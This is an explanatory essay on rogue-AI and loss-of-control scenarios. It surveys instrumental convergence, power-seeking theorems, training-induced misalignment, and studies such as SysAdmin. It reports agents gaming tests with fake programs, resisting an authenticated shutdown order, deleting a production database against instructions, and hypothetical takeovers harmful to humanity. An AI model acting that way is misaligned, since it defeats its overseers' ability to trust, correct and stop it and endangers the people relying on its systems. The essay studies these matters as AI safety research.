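# Rogue AI scenarios: how a misaligned system that disregards people could take control of digital systems

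## What is meant by a rogue AI taking control of digital systems?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, acts outside human authority and resists correction. In the scenarios that worry researchers most, such a system also gains control of the computers and networks that run banks, hospitals, power grids and governments, and it gives no weight to the people who depend on them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces this worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing later cited. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener shared it. No machine of their time could have behaved this way, but the concern has become practical now that companies sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

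### Models, agents and misalignment

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, developers run a large network of simple connected units on billions or trillions of examples. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths, called weights, are in effect a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is why so many scenarios involve copying the weights.

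A later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, uses rewards. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can get a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned something other than what the researchers meant to teach, even though the score was sound.

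A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. "Goal" here does not imply conscious intent. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

A misaligned chatbot can do harm only through what it writes, but an AI agent has more ways to act. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. With the right permissions, it can run code, make payments, open accounts and delegate work to other agents. Developers usually test an agent first in a sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to the internet or to files to contain any damage. However, leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a sandbox weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it.

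People can keep control of an AI system by aligning it, or by containing and monitoring it. A system is rogue only if both fail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may still control a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough.

### Reach, persistence and command

"Control of digital systems" can mean at least three things, and a scenario may grant one of them without the others.

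Reach is the number and variety of machines on which a system can act. A 2023 story by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell illustrates reach almost in isolation. In it, an email-writing assistant spreads through a large part of the population and slowly makes people more anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. The assistant affects an enormous number of conversations, but it does not hide, and nothing in the story stops its makers from withdrawing it.

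Persistence is the ability to keep running when people try to remove the system. Gruetzemacher describes a contained system that leaves dormant copies on scattered devices, where they control nothing. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these alone would be enough for it to survive in one place. Surviving somewhere is therefore much easier than running anything important, and proof that a system could survive is little evidence that it could run important systems.

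Command is the power to decide what machines do for the people who rely on them. An agent can have command of a single important machine without having reach or persistence. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This was a serious misuse of command, but it ended with the deletion.

*CyberChain Reaction*, a 2025 scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, includes all three. An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline and eventually get their machines back, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people would decide what happens to the world, and nobody could reverse it. That would require command on a far larger scale and indefinite persistence.

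People can also hand over much of this control in advance. Bengio and colleagues single out three features of the setting in which an AI works: its access to resources and channels, its permissions, and the criticality of the systems it is connected to. A utility that puts an agent in charge of a power grid gives it command that an agent with wide access but few permissions could gain only by breaking rules.

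### Losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody can govern what at least one general-purpose AI system does, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that still appears in the new edition's glossary and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The newer wording clearly includes disasters from which people recover, but with ruinous losses. Gruetzemacher builds on this by arguing that a recoverable loss of control calls for a response plan, while only work done beforehand is useful against an irrecoverable one.

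Other definitions are broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that, read literally, this already happens whenever a model cheats on a test its user wanted it to take honestly. They doubt that the drafters meant it so broadly, because the Code also treats loss of control as a risk to the whole European market.

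The severe condition can arise in two ways. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions and come to rely on AI for so much of business, government or daily life that they gradually lose control. This can happen without any system disobeying an order, and it is the concern of writing on "gradual disempowerment". In active loss of control, the AI system itself evades or opposes oversight, for instance by concealing what it does or by resisting shutdown. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control and discusses some of the passive kind under human autonomy.

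The distinction matters most to the people who have to respond. Gruetzemacher, who divides the field into "adversarial" and "accidental" cases, argues that an adversary adapts to countermeasures, whereas an accident stops once people break the connections that feed it. His accidental cases include trading or energy systems that compete for resources faster than anyone can intervene, which is neither a voluntary handover nor a revolt. The categories also overlap, because a society that can no longer manage without its AI systems will find it harder to switch off one that misbehaves.

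### Twelve scenarios on one scale

Stix and colleagues tried to determine how severe an event must be to count as loss of control by studying how the term is used. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for scenarios that traced a causal path to an outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

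They wanted to place the 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From the result they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is the present value of a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events.
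- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict and none are deviations. The bounded scenarios are two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The strict scenarios all end in extinction.

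The estimated costs within the bounded group vary enormously. The email assistant would cost about $6.3 billion a year, assuming it gives an anxiety disorder to an additional 1% of American adults. AI systems seizing control of electricity supply would cost $2.26 trillion, the midpoint of the estimates for 5% and 15% of American and European demand going unmet for three months. A pandemic that kills between 25% and 35% of humanity would cost $120 trillion, with each life valued at $50,000. These figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

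A more basic limitation is that the chart ranks scenarios by cost alone. Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same estimate for both axes, which puts all 12 points on one diagonal. The chart cannot show an event that is devastating but quickly stopped, or one that is mild but impossible to undo. This is a particular problem for studying takeover. Gruetzemacher notes that an irrecoverable loss of control need not kill everyone and might instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. That outcome would be as permanent as extinction, but nobody knows how to express its cost in dollars.

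Stix and colleagues infer from the empty bottom corner that "loss of control" does not cover the AI mishaps that had occurred by the time of their study. This seems right as a description of how researchers use the phrase. But the inference needs care, because people who write about catastrophic risk have little reason to write up small failures, and the study predates the incidents of 2026. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

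### A dispute about the word "control"

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the concept rests on "surprisingly weak foundations", because people who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish first what control is. Stix and colleagues looked to other safety-critical industries for help but found little. In the nuclear sector alone, "loss of control" can refer to a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source. A former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute also calls the notion "quite slippery" in the forum essay *Engineering a Safer World*.

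Chin and colleagues propose that control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account it has four requirements:

1. People must be able to choose their goals and revise them.
2. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
4. The parts of the system they rely on must not work at cross purposes.

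An AI could break any of these. For example, it might corrupt the information a government relies on without ever issuing a command. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, and the AI responsible could be far less capable than a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work).

The proposal is broad. If control means getting what one sets out to get, then many ordinary failures count as losing it, and Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Narrower definitions are more useful to a regulator who needs to know when to declare an emergency. For judging takeover scenarios, though, it is valuable to separate people losing control from an AI gaining it. A rogue system that cripples hospital networks has deprived people of control, but it has not thereby gained the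 ability to run hospitals or anything else. A scenario in which the system does gain that ability needs to include an explanation of how.

### The scenario at issue

The rogue AI scenario is active, severe and unintended by any human. Uuk and colleagues call this "unintentional" active loss of control, and note that "unintentional" describes the people involved, not the AI.

Unintended loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person supplies the hostile purpose. Somebody could instruct an AI to undermine human control, and Bengio and colleagues mention possible motives ranging from malice to an ethical objection to restricting AI systems at all. Anyone arguing for the unintended scenario also has to explain where the purpose comes from when nobody supplied it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to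 use them against oversight, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In misuse, an instruction can meet the propensity condition. The two categories can overlap, because a person might deliberately release a highly autonomous agent and then find that they cannot call it back, which leaves the agent outside anyone's control whatever the person originally wanted.

IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes people losing control "gradually, and then suddenly", rather than in the overnight attack shown in films. The system also wouldn't need to hate its makers, as machines in films do. If it had a use for a hospital's computers and no goal that concerned the patients, it could do the same damage as a hostile system.

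## Why would an AI system seek control that nobody gave it?

The usual answer is that control would help a system achieve its other goals, so it could seek power without valuing it for its own sake or having anything like a human drive to dominate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems with very different goals would arrive at the same few subgoals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel.

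Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the subgoals that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed. They include staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, gathering resources and information, improving one's own reasoning and keeping options open. Applied to an AI agent, the argument has four steps:

1. The system has a goal whose success depends on what happens in the future.
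2. If people switch the system off or change its goal, that success becomes less likely.
3. Money, computing power, information and access help with almost any goal.
4. The system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and correction, and to gain power, almost whatever its goal is.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to survive because it cannot fetch the coffee if it no longer exists. *Rogue AIs*, a chapter of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, uses the same example but adds that simple, easily achieved goals give a system little reason to gather more power, while ambitious goals pursued with little supervision give it much more. The coffee robot has a reason to survive until the coffee arrives, and perhaps none after that. A system's reason to seek control therefore depends a lot on what its goal is and how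 far into the future that goal extends.

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If this is right, a system could be highly intelligent and still not conclude that it should leave people in charge.

### Counting goals at a fork

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward, R(s), in each state s. The reward function R represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

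Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, A, in which people have switched it off. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three end states, B, C and D. The agent cares only about which end state it reaches. It values the four at 10, 5, 2 and 0, but an observer does not know which state has which value. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the values. The agent goes left only if A has the value 10, so it goes left in 6 of the assignments and right in the other 18.

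Three-quarters of these goals therefore favour the right branch, which avoids shutdown, even though the agent has no special aversion to shutdown. With n end states on the right and one on the left, the share is n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 99.

Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. They considered every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. If the right branch contains a copy of everything the left branch offers, and the agent can reach each branch only by choosing it at the fork, then for any reward function, at least as many shuffled versions favour going right as going left. They also showed that agents maximising long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown when there are several other states they could end up in. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's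 actual score.

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the example has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

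Even in this model, the option with less power is sometimes better. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one road leads to a place from which an agent can reach three end states, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of those three. The agent has more power at the first place (3/4 against 2/3). Yet the second road is better for two-thirds of goals, because going through the first place would be a detour.

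The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Their paper was a reply to critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had suggested that the worry comes from projecting human instincts onto machines. The fork example answers this criticism well because its agent has no instincts.

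### From useful to pursued

Something can be useful without being worth the trouble. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of a person's aims but would take more time than most people want to give it. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so are trivial things like free birthday candles.

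Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are random and asks which choices rationality alone would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The bias towards keeping present desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent still has.

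The negative part of Gallow's result depends on what "random" means in his model, which treats the value of each possible world as independent of the value of every other. Real goals are probably more regular. A system that values some product in one world will probably value it in a nearly identical world too, and if it wants as much of the product as possible, resources will help it in almost every world.

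Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses more on how far agents would pursue power. The takeover argument requires that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. This is a much stronger claim than that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue it. Most people want money, but very few rob banks, because most also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

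Thorstad also has objections to the theorems themselves, one of which the fork illustrates. If the single "off" state were replaced with nine harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep in a different room, the left branch would have nine end states and the right would still have three. The share of goals that favour the left would then rise from one-quarter to three-quarters. If adding such states would make agents choose the left, the danger is easy to remove. If it would not, because any sensible agent would treat the nine rooms as much the same, then counting end states is not a good guide to behaviour.

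Another objection is that counting the bad goals an agent could have is a poor way to estimate its chance of having one. Thorstad imagines someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions of this person's preferences that favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to be a criminal. Even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would not show that they take resources from people, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture.

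The sheep-counting objection seems right, because the shares depend on how the modeller divides up the world, so nobody should read "three-quarters" as a forecast. The analogies with people are weaker. Scruples restrain a would-be bank robber, but people dispute whether an AI system would have any similar restraint. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random, but reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

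Tarsney defends a weaker claim than Bostrom's. Using a more general model than Turner and colleagues do, he shows that power is to some extent a convergent goal, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an agent might have to choose between a large sum of money and access to a laboratory, where neither gives it everything the other does. The ranking becomes clearer when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an option that lets it bring about any outcome includes whatever the alternatives offer. This makes the theory harder to test, because it predicts much less about the agents researchers can study today than about systems that could plausibly take over.

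### How training could supply the goals

Developers do not pick goals at random, so the argument also needs an explanation of how training could produce a goal that makes power attractive. In a well-known 2022 account, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a single capable model on a wide range of computer tasks and has people score the results. The scorers make mistakes and have blind spots, so the model scores higher on some tasks by telling them what they want to hear or hiding a failure than by being honest.

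Training strengthens whatever leads the model to work out what will score well and do it. Such a model looks obedient, because obedience usually scores well. But if it reaches a position where people can no longer correct it, it no longer has that reason to obey. If it pursues a high score, it would do better by controlling the scoring than by earning the points. Cotra's argument assumes that the company takes no special precautions against this.

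Richard Ngo and colleagues also start from reward hacking in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They point out that penalising power-seeking whenever someone sees it could backfire. Because power-seeking often leads to results that earn rewards, the penalties might teach a model to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. They cite an experiment in which language models took the most power-seeking actions after researchers fine-tuned them to maximise a game's score.

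An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the scoring is sound, as with the one that kept going to the coin's old place. In another case Thorstad recounts, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to treat a means as an end. *Rogue AIs* suggests that people do the same with money, wanting it first for what it buys and later for itself. If training often rewards a model for gaining access or resources on the way to other goals, the model might come to pursue them even when they serve no further purpose. It would not need to reason through the four steps to do so.

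Sceptics doubt that any of this carries over to large language models. Thorstad notes that the key collector was a simple program that knew one game, whereas a language model has trained on text about nearly everything people do and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also tried a scenario of Russell's on OpenAI's GPT-4o. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Gallow adds that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than something arbitrary, and that most technology does its work without wanting anything.

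The sceptics can also dispute the first step, because a model that answers a request and stops may have no goal that outlasts the request. Tarsney agrees that language models are not very agentic on their own, though developers increasingly build them into systems that plan and act. He thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove from such systems.

But a system can understand what people want and still not do it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 mini failed to compile a database program. It read the test file and then wrote a fake program that gave the answers the test expected. Its written reasoning described the plan as a wrapper "that satisfies its checks", so it does not seem to have misunderstood what the test was for. This is a reason not to treat GPT-4o's good answer about tumours as evidence of how an agent would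 act. The run is not much evidence of a far-reaching goal, since the cheating served only the task at hand.

### Measuring power-seeking in current models

Azarm and colleagues designed the SysAdmin study to measure power-seeking directly. They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. They put seven models in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer and gave them routine administrative work. Each task had an adequate harmless solution, but also gave the model a chance to take more than it needed. For example, a model that had to secure remote logins could also give itself lasting access.

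Each run had ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and used one of four sets of instructions. The first included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The second included a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The third included both, and the fourth included neither. Each model completed ten runs with each set of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

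Another AI model, acting as judge, flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) as power-seeking. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these and rejected the other 11. To test the judge, the researchers also ran 40 separate trials in which they told a model to seek power, and the judge caught every one. The table gives each model's rates, averaged over the four conditions. The power-seeking figures include a statistical correction for the judge's errors.

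| Model | Power-seeking | Gaming the tests | Resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 2.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 8.4% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 1.8% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Even the highest power-seeking figure is probably too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro often moved on to later tasks in the queue before anyone had assigned them, guessing the instructions from the task names. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination (the model making things up) rather than strategy.

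The last column is harder to interpret. Partway through some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct verification code, ordering the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 usually refused, saying the message came through the user's channel and was probably a trick. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, which the system could not provide. Azarm and colleagues score these refusals separately, though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. The models' stated reasons concern whether the order was genuine, and a careful human administrator might also hesitate. But the motive makes little difference to an operator who urgently needs to stop an agent.

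The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common here, contrary to what the instrumental argument would lead us to expect. The judge flagged 2% of tasks when the instructions contained neither statement and 1% when they contained only the threat, though the study is too small to detect modest effects. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed earlier when its pass rate was below 70%, and it said openly that it was doing so to get above the threshold.

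Power-seeking was also more common on longer tasks, at 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer assignments may be riskier, or the higher rate may just reflect confused models making more mistakes, as Azarm and colleagues suspect for Gemini. The study is also limited because reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, and because ten short tasks may be too few for a long-range plan to be useful.

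*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested motives more broadly in 13 models. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on self-preservation, power-seeking, curiosity beyond the task, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which is seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. One of the two power-seeking tests uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations with no task to complete, to see whether a model prefers power for its own sake. In the other, the model plans a task over several turns under rising pressure, and it scores higher if plans to accumulate resources appear early. One of the self-preservation tests takes dilemmas that a model answers consistently, changes them so that the usual answer would threaten the model's survival, and counts how often the model switches.

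Scores for power-seeking and self-preservation were intermediate and varied widely between models. They are not comparable with the low rates in the SysAdmin study. Huang and colleagues asked models what they would choose or plan in situations designed to bring out these motives, and a model may choose the power-seeking answer without ever acting on it. Azarm and colleagues observed what models did during ordinary work.

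Huang and colleagues ran three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the average motive score was 18% to 33% higher with reasoning. This weakens the hope that better reasoning will rid models of bad goals, though three models from one developer are a narrow basis for a general claim. Retraining one Qwen model against its worst motives helped only partly. In simulations that pushed it towards harmful objectives, it carried out the harmful act undetected in 25% of cases, down from 32%.

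Huang and colleagues also found that the strongest motives were sycophancy and bias in favour of AI, on which many models scored around 0.5 or more. They attribute the sycophancy to training that rewards human approval, and Cotra's story begins with the same kind of training. Their motive tests do not examine whether a model would go on to take control of the people whose approval it seeks.

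## Would such a system treat people as disposable?

An AI system could seek power and still take care of people. If it cared deeply about human lives, it might seize control because it expected to protect people better than their governments do. Scenarios in which a takeover ends badly for humanity therefore need a separate assumption, that the system gives human welfare no weight or so little that almost anything else outweighs it. Even a system that cared nothing for people might leave them alone if its goal were modest. Instrumental convergence may explain why a system would want power, but what it then did to people would depend on its values and on whether it still needed them.

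### The argument from indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have made the best-known case that people would die. MIRI's *The Problem*, which they helped write, compares humanity under an indifferent superintelligence to crabgrass on a construction site. The builders don't hate the crabgrass, but it is growing where they want to put a building.

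People use sunlight, water, land and food, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for its own goal. Although the rest of the solar system holds far more of both, Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could harvest both the Sun and Earth's living things, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze Earth even if the AI never touched the planet.

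People could also threaten such a system. They might be unable to defeat a superintelligence by themselves, but people who have built one can build another with different goals. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all indefinitely. One commenter disagrees, arguing that a civilisation of advanced machines could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using few resources compared with what it takes to feed that person.

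People could also die as a side effect. If machines build more machines at an exponential rate, MIRI expects their waste and heat to make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who rejects much of Soares's case, finds this much more plausible than the story about the Sun. He considers the energy stored in plants and animals negligible by comparison.

Soares accepts that all of this describes an AI completely indifferent to people, and that it takes a further argument to show that a real AI would be indifferent. The AI would also have to be able to manage without people, which no existing system can do.

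### How long people would stay useful

People make the chips that AI systems run on, and they build and repair the data centres and power stations. Until robots can do that work, a system that killed its workforce would soon lose its electricity. Anyone describing a scenario in which people die early therefore has to explain how the machines keep running. At this stage, even a system that didn't care about people at all would have a reason to keep many of them alive, though not necessarily to treat them well or to spare those whose work it didn't need.

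In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people could stay useful long after AI systems surpass them at every task. Their argument depends on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less able than oneself can be worthwhile. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

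Suppose that an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of chips. Any computing time it uses to steer repair robots is time it can't use to find primes. People don't run on chips, so the AI might gain by paying them to look after its servers. But if the AI is short of energy instead, this argument fails, because people would use more energy than the AI to do the same job. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

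MIRI replies that comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking what the other side has or replacing it. Horses could still pull carts after cars were invented, but their numbers collapsed because people had found a better use for the resources horses consumed. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. In the prime-number example, the AI would also have strong reason to design repair robots that needed very little computing, and each improvement would lower the maximum it would pay a human.

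People who expect AI systems not to trade with humans at all often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this is because we can't communicate with ants. They could do plenty of useful jobs in small spaces, but nobody can explain the jobs to them or agree on a price. People and AI systems can talk to each other, which removes one obstacle to trade, though it doesn't prevent the stronger side from taking what it wants.

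### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to work out when a misaligned AI would prefer trade to violence. Under current law, the company that owns such an AI can switch it off or retrain it at will, so the AI has little to lose by attacking first. The table shows the payoffs they assign, with the AI's listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
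| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans, although both sides would prefer mutual peace to mutual war. A treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

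Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. Each bargain might be worth 3 units of value to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side would have 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

This calculation values a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges required, but with enough discounting, no number of exchanges is sufficient. If each exchange is worth only γ times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With these payoffs, an AI that discounts by more than 0.06% per exchange would rather attack. The payoffs are only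 illustrative, but the result is clearly sensitive to the AI's patience.

The game also gives victory a fixed value, but a victorious AI could use what it had seized to build replacements for human workers. Peace is not guaranteed even when trade is worth more to both sides, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to cooperate.

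War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to bargain. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, fighting would be worth 40% of the total to each, and both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% to it and 4% to humans. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but humans might get very little from it. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could win without losses and needed nothing from people, would have no reason to cooperate. They would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves, partly to delay that situation.

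### Would a victorious AI spare anyone?

Once an AI has won and no longer needs people, their survival depends on what it would cost to spare them and on whether the AI has any motive to pay. The cost would be very small. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors but leaves a gap so that light can reach Earth. If r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the gap takes up this share of the sky around the Sun:

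πr² / 4πd² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than one part in two billion. Yudkowsky argues that a system would not give something up just because it is a tiny share of what it has. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it.

Christiano, replying to Soares, draws the opposite conclusion from equally small numbers. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is around $100 a year, and people readily spend more than that on protecting the environment or on honouring gods they don't believe in.

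An AI could acquire a faint concern for people in several ways. In the discussion under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano points out that developers train models to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and that training usually rewards kindness to humans. Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents of human evolution that made people kind, and infers that other minds would probably lack kindness. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion, because if so many separate things can produce a little kindness, it is probably not so rare.

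Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's concern for people would have to take exactly the right form. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe ways it could go wrong. An AI might grant every human wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could also interfere, so that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first want to alter it, just as people who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites that eat their hosts alive.

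Christiano finds this misleading about what helping someone involves. He argues that most people who try to help a creature, and find that it dreads their help as much as death, try something else. An AI with a weak wish to respect what people want would not need a perfect theory of human values to notice that they want to stay alive. In response, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares still call extinction overwhelmingly more likely, but they deny that the book's title expresses complete certainty.

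Christiano has the stronger argument here. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a mind trained on human writing would have no preference about humans, even one worth only a billionth of its resources. But this doesn't make survival probable. The AI could want something unpleasant for humans, and a weak preference for keeping them alive wouldn't protect them if killing them helped the AI win.

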